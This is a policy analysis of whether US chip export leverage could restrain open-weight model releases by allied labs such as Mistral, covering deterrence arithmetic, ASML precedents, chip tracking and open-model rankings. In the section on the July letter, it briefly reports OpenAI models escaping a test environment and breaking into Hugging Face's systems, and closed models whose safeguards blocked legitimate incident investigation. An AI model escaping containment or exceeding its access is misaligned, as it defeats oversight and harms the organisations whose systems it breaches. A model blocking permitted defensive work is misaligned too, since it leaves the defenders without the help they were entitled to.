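A second lab has the same 30,000 chips installed and faces the same threat, but it has no order pending. It risks only purchases it might want to make later. If it values those at $150 million today, its expected loss is $75 million, and it publishes. A lab that rents from an American cloud company would risk more than either, since it could lose access to the chips it is using now.

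The model so far assumes that a lab which complies keeps its order. If q is the probability of losing the chips anyway, the lab publishes when

G > (p − q) × V

If the first lab sees a 40% chance that Washington will block its order over something else, such as a trade dispute, complying is worth only (0.5 − 0.4) × $600 million = $60 million, and the lab publishes. It still believes the threat, but it no longer thinks complying would do much to protect its order.

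### Staged deliveries and the last lab to comply

The sender has more to withhold if it delivers the chips in stages. If all 30,000 arrive in one shipment, the lab can publish its weights the next day without putting any undelivered chips at risk. The table assumes six batches of 5,000, delivered three months apart, with the other figures unchanged and no later purchases expected.

| Months after first delivery | Chips still to come | Expected loss from publishing | Lab's choice |
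|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | $250 million | Keep private |
| 6 | 15,000 | $150 million | Keep private |
| 9 | 10,000 | $100 million | Either |
| 12 | 5,000 | $50 million | Publish |
| 15 | 0 | None | Publish |

Delivering chips in stages gives Washington about nine months of influence over a lab. That influence lasts longer only if the lab keeps ordering, which is plausible as long as each generation of chips is much better than the last. The threat to withhold chips is therefore better suited to delaying publication than to banning it. A lab might wait nine months while software makers repair the flaws its model can find. A model that would still be dangerous after two years needs a limit that doesn't depend on the delivery schedule.

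The threat is also less likely to work when more labs could publish. Suppose ten allied labs could each publish a comparable model, and each has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Labs do not decide independently, and one visible punishment might frighten the rest into complying. But each lab that complies also raises the reward for publishing, G, for the others. If nine labs keep their models private, the tenth would be the only option for users who want an open model from an allied country.

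### Pressure over chip-making machines

The closest precedent is American influence over sales of the machines that print chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Japanese companies make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The United States can influence these sales partly because the machines contain US technology.

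The Dutch government stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China without waiting for its allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons for not waiting: Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. Less than four months later the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and not to replace the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

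By April 2024 American officials were pressing the Dutch to stop servicing chipmaking machines already in China and had reportedly asked Japan to widen its controls, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In December 2024 the United States extended its own controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that the United States expected both countries to announce related controls in exchange.

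In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The sponsors have since narrowed the bill, but it still contained a countrywide restriction on ASML's DUV immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

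The Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this reach "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). That may be too late, because Congress could vote in mid-December. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) puts the bill's chance of defeat at almost nil while it remains attached to the defence budget. The two countries still cooperate, and the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports.

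This history is good evidence that close allies will accept expensive restrictions on technology under American pressure, but it applies poorly to model weights. A handful of companies make lithography machines, whereas many labs can publish a model. The machines also need constant maintenance, which a government can withhold after the sale, while downloaded weights need nothing further from the lab. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, but it has no general limit on releases by American developers that it could ask allies to match.

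The sequence also makes American assurances less credible. Cebul and colleagues quote Schelling's example of a promise that is hard to make believable, "I won't try again for the second mile". The Dutch made concessions in 2019 and 2023, and by 2026 they faced a bill that demanded more. Their government could reasonably conclude that a concession on model weights would also be followed by further demands.

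### Chips as a threat in other disputes

Washington has threatened allies' chip supplies over matters unrelated to China. In an August 2025 post, Trump promised tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies, and said he would "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". The Star's *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal* (2025) quotes the post. The next day a European Commission spokeswoman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

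The United States has not carried out the chip part of this threat against its closest allies, and there is no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which it withheld AI chips from any treaty ally to change that ally's policy. France, for example, had a digital tax when the threat was made, and ordinary French buyers still need no licence for AI chips. Canada did give way in a similar dispute. Two months before the post, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's planned digital tax, and Ottawa soon said it would withdraw the tax, according to Energy Daily. But Canada was protecting its trade with the United States, which is worth far more to it than a supply of chips. The June 2026 order cut off users of Anthropic's models in allied countries along with everyone else, but it included no demands on their governments.

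Threats over taxes make a later threat over weights less effective. In his concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes how South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. Its leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. A French lab that kept its weights private could be in a similar position (a high q in the model) if it then lost its chips because of a tax it had no power to repeal.

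Pauly proposes tying each demand to its own punishment, as the Obama administration did when it separated Iran's nuclear programme from disputes over missiles. BIS could write a rule under which a lab's access to chips depended only on whether it published its weights. But BIS could not bind Congress, and the MATCH Act shows that Congress may demand more of an ally than earlier agreements required.

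### What the United States would lose

Refusing one lab's order would cost little now, because Nvidia could probably sell the 30,000 chips to someone else. AI companies are competing for hardware, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that the related shortage of memory chips will last well into the 2030s. A threat against a single lab is therefore more believable than the usual warnings about lost sales imply.

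The harm would grow if other buyers concluded that their own supply was at risk. The Center for AI Safety, which favours tracking chips, warns that broad restrictions create demand for Chinese alternatives. Huawei cannot supply Europe in quantity soon, so the danger is that Nvidia would lose customers gradually. China's experience suggests that replacing foreign suppliers is slow. CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs, despite years of American and Dutch controls. But China now requires its chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home, which suggests that a government that has lost access once will pay for inferior local products to avoid losing it again.

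European governments and companies are trying to reduce their dependence. On 2 December 2026 Jetten and President Macron hosted the first summit of the Tech Creators Coalition, founded by eight companies that include ASML and Mistral. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within seven years, and its plans include AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training models. The new centres would reduce Europe's reliance on American cloud companies, but for the next few years they would probably need large numbers of American-designed chips. Washington could therefore have less power to switch off rented computing but more influence over chip supply.

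South Korea's national-model competition and chip designers help reduce its dependence on the United States, while the Gulf states rely mainly on their US investments for protection. If Washington used access to chips to restrict what any of these countries published, all of them would have reason to spend more on alternatives.

Europe could also retaliate. In its account of the 2023 deal, CSIS judged that the Dutch and Japanese chokepoints in chip-making were even stronger than the American ones. The factories that make Nvidia's best chips use machines from the Dutch company ASML, which became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. A Dutch restriction on those machines would hurt ASML badly and seems very unlikely over one lab's release. It would be a little less unlikely if allies adopted what the political scientist Victor Cha calls "collective resilience". USC Center on Public Diplomacy's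 *Weaponized Interdependence and Collective Resilience* describes this as a strategy in which allies respond together when someone coerces one of them.

### Chips that report their location

Better technology could help with some of these problems. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Like the MATCH Act, it may pass as part of the annual defence bill.

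The strictest mechanism under discussion is a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Paris gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

- 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Beijing is more than 8,000 kilometres from Paris, so the chip cannot be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay a reply but not make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

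The committee's text accepts periodic on-site audits as well as pings, according to a definition quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), and the Commerce Department would choose among the methods within a year of enactment. Rehman objects that an operator could move chips before an inspection it knew was coming. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that the tracking feature could give attackers a way into systems, including those in allied countries.

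Location checks would make a cut-off harder to evade, because a banned lab would have more trouble obtaining somebody else's chips. They would not directly affect publication. The checks would confirm that a French lab's chips were in France, where they were supposed to be, whether the lab was training a model for release or serving customers.

### Chips that enforce rules

More ambitious proposals would build usage rules into the hardware. The table compares them with location checks.

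| Mechanism | Could it block a training run? | Could it stop the lab copying out finished weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | No | No |
| Chip that needs a licence code renewed regularly | Yes, once the code expires | No |
| Limit on how many chips can work together at full speed | Yes, if the run is large | No |
| Tamper-resistant record of what the chip computed | Not by itself, but inspectors could act on it during a long run | No |

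Renewable codes would change the lab's calculation most. The lab with 30,000 installed chips and no order pending published its weights because its expected loss was only $75 million. If Washington could let the codes for the installed chips expire, the lab would also risk losing the use of those chips. Even at $20,000 each, a low figure for chips the lab has already paid for, the expected loss would rise to 0.5 × ($600 million + $150 million), or $375 million, and the lab would keep its weights private.

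The same feature would make American assurances harder to believe. A buyer would know that US officials could disable its data centre in any future dispute, so it would have good reason to pay more for chips without the feature. Labs could also keep using the older chips they already own, which would lack the feature.

None of these mechanisms stops publication, because finished weights are an ordinary file. A lab has to save them during training and move them to other machines to serve customers. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 3 is a 675-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A computer with no controlled chip could upload it in an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

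A chip could in theory encrypt the weights with a key that the lab never receives. The lab could not then run its own model on other hardware or examine it freely. A government seems very unlikely to pay for a national model on those terms, particularly if an American company or agency held the key.

### Limits that allies write themselves

A negotiated arrangement would avoid several of these difficulties. The December 2024 controls on chip-making tools offer a template. Exclusions could apply if BIS had named the exporting country or if that country had "equivalent" controls of its own (Blank Rome, 2024). For model weights, an ally would pass its own release limit, perhaps a requirement to test models above a certain size, and the United States would promise that the ally's labs could keep buying chips.

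Under a law limiting release, the ally's regulator could examine a model before release and fine a lab that ignored the rules. The law would apply to every lab in the country, regardless of which chips it had used or whether it had any on order. It would also separate release limits from disputes over taxes, at least formally. In the EU, such a limit could build on the Commission's existing powers under the AI Act.

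An agreement on weights would be slow to negotiate. CSIS points out that changing Dutch and Japanese export controls takes democratic consent and a lot of legislative work, and that a mandate from Washington makes both harder. It also reports that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back contact with foreign governments. An agreement on weights would need more governments than the lithography deal did, since France, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and the UAE all have labs that publish weights. The EU would at least be easier to deal with than on export controls, because the AI Act applies in every member state.

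The United States would also need something to offer. It could give an Emirati company permanent access to chips in place of permission that expires. French and Japanese buyers already get chips without a licence, so access would be an incentive for them only if the United States first threatened to remove it. It could instead offer them guaranteed delivery dates during the shortage, or share its methods for testing models. The lithography deal suggests that offering to impose the same release limit on American developers first would be more persuasive.

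## What release limits on allied labs would achieve while others publish

If every allied government passed a release limit and every lab in those countries obeyed it, developers in China and the United States could still publish whatever they liked. The fourth premise of the argument from chips to weights is that limits on allied labs would change what the world can download, and that Washington wants such limits. As of early December 2026, neither claim holds, because allied labs do not make the strongest open models and the open models that worry American officials are Chinese.

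### Open models by country

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into a single score. The evaluations cover areas including office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. The table gives November 2026 scores for the models in *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of the company's comparison of selected open-weight models.

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
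|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 |
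| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI | UAE | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | United States | 14 |

If Mistral and MBZUAI had kept their weights private, the seven highest-scoring models would still be available. A limit on allied labs lowers the top score among downloadable models only if an allied model holds it, and the drop equals that model's lead over the best open model from anywhere else.

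- With everyone else publishing, A = 26 and R = 46, so the limit removes nothing.
- If no Chinese lab had ever published, R would be 31, and the limit would still remove nothing.

On this measure, Washington would have to stop an American developer as well as the Chinese ones before it gained anything from stopping Mistral.

A general score is only a rough guide to danger, and a government would more likely limit a release because of a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. Mistral is closer to the lead in this area but still behind. In results Mistral published from a separate Artificial Analysis test, in which models find, reproduce and repair security flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, against 56% for Xiaomi's model and 57% for DeepSeek's.

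Mistral's strongest claim concerns programming. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company considers Large 4 the best open model built in the West and puts it narrowly ahead of all others on a coding index. But Mistral's published comparisons used Kimi K3, and Moonshot released the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, about a week later.

A limit would still deprive researchers of new versions of Apertus, which has open training data, and designers of Black Forest Labs' image models, which the index does not cover. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A European bank that distrusts Chinese models would have to choose an American one.

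Limiting releases by allied labs might even reduce safety slightly. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate among the open models it measured, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about half. Although a determined attacker can train those refusals away, a casual one may not bother, and would find a model that refuses less often if Large 4 were unavailable.

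### The release of Kimi K3

China's lead in open models is older than Kimi K3. On 30 April 2026 all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models came from Chinese labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best of them scored 54, six points behind the leading closed model. A year earlier the best open model had scored 22 and trailed by 13 points. (The company has since changed its tests, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

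Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July 2026, first through its own service. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on the version of the index then in use, third among all models, open or closed. It was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The next-highest open model, GLM-5.2, had 51.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

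This sequence is a problem for anyone who wants to use chips to prevent publication. A lab that cannot serve all its customers loses less by giving the weights away, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. By November nearly twenty hosting companies offered K3.1 Pro, including the American firm Databricks. Withholding chips from an allied lab could likewise leave it short of hardware for its own service and give it one more reason to publish.

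K3 also shortened the time that governments thought they had. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared that estimate with the launch of K3 ten weeks later. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because K3's high general score does not show that it had caught up in hacking.

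Moonshot was more cautious with the successor. It launched K3.1 Pro in late October but held back the weights until early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Before publication, the company removed hacking data from the model's training, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot also explained how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, in an account that *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes as unusually frank for a product launch.

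Moonshot did this voluntarily, and the description comes from the company itself. Someone with the weights might also be able to train the ability back in. Even so, Moonshot's choice weakens the common assumption that Chinese labs will publish everything they can build.

### If the United States and China agreed to stop

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed in early 2027 that no developer in either country would publish a model stronger than K3.1 Pro. Copies of K3.1 Pro would keep circulating, so R would stay at 46. A limit on allied labs would still remove nothing at first, because their best model scores 26.

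The gap could close quickly. Mistral's previous open model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The next open model, Large 4, scored 21 points higher, and another gain of that size would bring Mistral to 47. This is not a forecast, because points are harder to gain at some levels than at others.

An allied lab could also start from Moonshot's weights. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, and Maier explains that the main difference is additional training by trial and feedback. A French or Korean lab could apply the same method to K3.1 Pro and publish a stronger model on its first attempt. An agreement that covered only models trained from scratch would not cover that model.

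Once A passed 46, only allied labs would release new and stronger open models, and the value of leverage from chip exports would change in several ways.

- American pressure would no longer send users to newer Chinese models, so Washington would lose less by applying it.
- Beijing would have its own reason to deny allied labs Chinese chips and rented computing. A lab cut off by Nvidia would have nowhere to go, which makes the threat more serious.
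- The reward for publishing would rise too. In the earlier example, a lab with 30,000 chips on order faced an expected loss of $300 million and stood to gain $100 million by publishing. If being the only supplier of new open models more than tripled that gain, the lab would publish despite the threat.

Leverage over allied labs would also help the United States in negotiations with Beijing. Chinese officials could fairly ask why Moonshot should keep its weights private if Mistral would take over its users. American negotiators could answer by promising to restrain allied labs, provided Beijing believed them.

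The allies would have a strong objection, because two governments would be keeping their countries' best models private while forbidding everyone else to publish an alternative. France would be much more likely to accept a limit it had helped write.

No such agreement exists, but Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. The thought experiment shows that the argument for using chip exports to limit open-weight releases is missing Chinese restraint, without which US leverage over allied labs would achieve little and with which it could achieve a lot.

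### American policy from July 2025 to December 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models as an American asset. It said they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and that the government should create favourable conditions for them while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. The plan was much tougher on chips, recommending that the government press allies to adopt matching export controls and use tools such as the foreign direct product rule if they refused. The White House was prepared to coerce allies over hardware bound for China, but it did not ask them to restrict their models.

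Since then, the dispute inside the administration has been about Chinese models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

After the launch of K3, officials considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Axios reporting. The article adds that putting a lab on the Entity List would effectively block American access to its technology. That claim seems too strong for open weights, because the list restricts what people may send to a company, and downloading a published file doesn't involve sending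 the company anything.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same week as the letter. He complained that Chinese labs had copied American models through distillation, not that they had released their models openly.

On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for testing models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people familiar with the framework said that testing was voluntary and applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The framework excluded American open-weight models, though officials might include them later if their abilities improved sharply.

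*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Most recently, officials have discussed an even milder measure, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from 20 November. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

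The use of Chinese models in the US and elsewhere helps explain why officials are worried. According to the same report, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October, and even a US government website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

An administration with these worries has little reason to stop Mistral, because each company that moves from Qwen to Large 4 is one fewer that depends on a Chinese developer. Washington would also struggle to justify demanding that French labs test their open models while American open models are exempt. Its attitude could change quickly, as it did over Fable 5 in June, but it would first have to change its view of open models, and as of early December there is no public sign of that.

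### The July letter

Reports of a possible ban on Chinese models prompted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's version (2026), dated 24 July, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. By 3 August the letter had more than 270, and Microsoft's version (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Canada's Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and Germany's SAP among them.

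The signatories' best argument is that open weights widen access to advanced AI. A hospital or a start-up can adapt a good model without training one from scratch, and no supplier can lock it in. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restrictions based on demonstrated harm.

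Many of them also stood to gain financially. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and that companies such as Replit, which build on other developers' models, save money by using open ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their argument, but it does not make the argument wrong.

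An incident that month supports the signatories' position. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it resembled hacking. The engineers finished the investigation with an open model from Z.AI, Nolan reports.

One incident cannot show whether openness generally favours defenders, and it provides little evidence about biology. Amodei replies to the letter that an AI model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Giving both sides the same model would then help the attacker more.

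### Anthropic's alternative and the case for stricter limits

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would miss the people he worries about, since terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate companies. He asked instead for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks are those that arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

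Critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei's proposal would favor Anthropic less than that suggests, because it would cover the company's own models and exempt the less capable ones that universities and start-ups produce. Open developers would still find it harder to comply, because they would have to show that a model is safe no matter who uses it.

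A meaningful test of an open model would also have to include versions that testers deliberately retrained to cause harm. Amodei thinks research may make such a test easier to pass. He cites work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which may offer a way to make open-weight models safer.

Özcan and colleagues go further than Amodei. Under their tiered scheme, a developer could share a riskier model with selected users without publishing it. They are concerned that one company can freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. A common standard would remove that difference between companies, at least in the countries that adopted it.

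Critics can object that countries that limit releases would lose users to countries that don't. Özcan and colleagues can reply that Europe's rules may influence developers elsewhere who want European customers, which Moonshot's treatment of K3.1 Pro makes somewhat plausible. But in the meantime, a standard that binds only allied labs does nothing about a dangerous Chinese release.

### Open models as independence from Washington

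Allied labs have a reason for publishing that neither Nvidia nor Anthropic shares. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in banking, manufacturing and health care ask above all for "business continuity". They fear losing access to a closed model, as users of Fable 5 did in June. Stock argued that "it's impossible to cut off access" once the weights are public.

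His argument has a limit because Mistral trains on Nvidia's chips. A customer with a copy of Large 4 can keep running it despite an American order against Mistral, but has no guarantee of getting a Large 5. That protection is still valuable to a bank that mainly wants its current system to keep working.

The more serious criticism is that Stock's selling point, that nobody can cut off the bank, also applies to criminals, which is what worries Amodei. Mistral's best reply is that the danger depends on what the model can do, and that Large 4 adds little to what criminals could already download. The scores support this for now, but the reply would fail if an allied lab took the lead, which is when a government would most want to limit releases.

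Allied governments that funded national models to reduce Washington's influence would find an American release limit especially hard to accept, because it would give Washington influence over those models. Imposing one would therefore do political damage beyond the usual drawbacks of coercing allies.

### What a chip condition could carry

The leverage from chip exports fades once the chips arrive, so it suits a testing requirement better than a permanent ban. Testing requires only a few weeks and some cooperation. Without any American condition requiring it, Mistral planned about three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, during which developers, security specialists and government authorities could examine the model.

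The earlier example of a lab with no order pending shows how much this matters. Publishing is worth $100 million to the lab, and its expected loss from defying Washington is $75 million. Suppose that waiting three weeks for a test costs it 5% of the value of publishing:

- Under a ban, obeying costs $100 million and defiance costs $75 million, so the lab publishes.
- Under a testing requirement, obeying costs $5 million and defiance still costs $75 million, so the lab submits the model.
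- If the model fails, keeping it private costs $100 million again, and the lab publishes.

A weak threat can therefore get a lab to allow testing, but not to withhold a dangerous model. Testing would still give software makers and health authorities some warning. A lab might also hesitate to publish a model officially found dangerous, since courts and customers would hold the release against it. But to make a failed test binding, Washington needs either a lab with a large chip order outstanding or an allied government willing to enforce the result.

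The European Commission could do that in France, and an American licence condition might only need to require the results of tests that the AI Act already mandates. The United Arab Emirates has no comparable law, so a chip licence for an Emirati lab would have to set more of the requirements itself.

Some published proposals connect chips with safety. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. None of these commitments concerns publishing weights, although a member country could limit releases in its domestic rules. The AI Diffusion Rule tied chips to security standards and exempted publication outright.

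Amodei's statement comes close to linking chip controls with model testing. He wants to keep chips from China partly because this hampers the training of models "out of reach of US law", and he wants every sufficiently capable model tested. But he does not propose making a French or Emirati lab's access to chips depend on whether it submits its models for testing.
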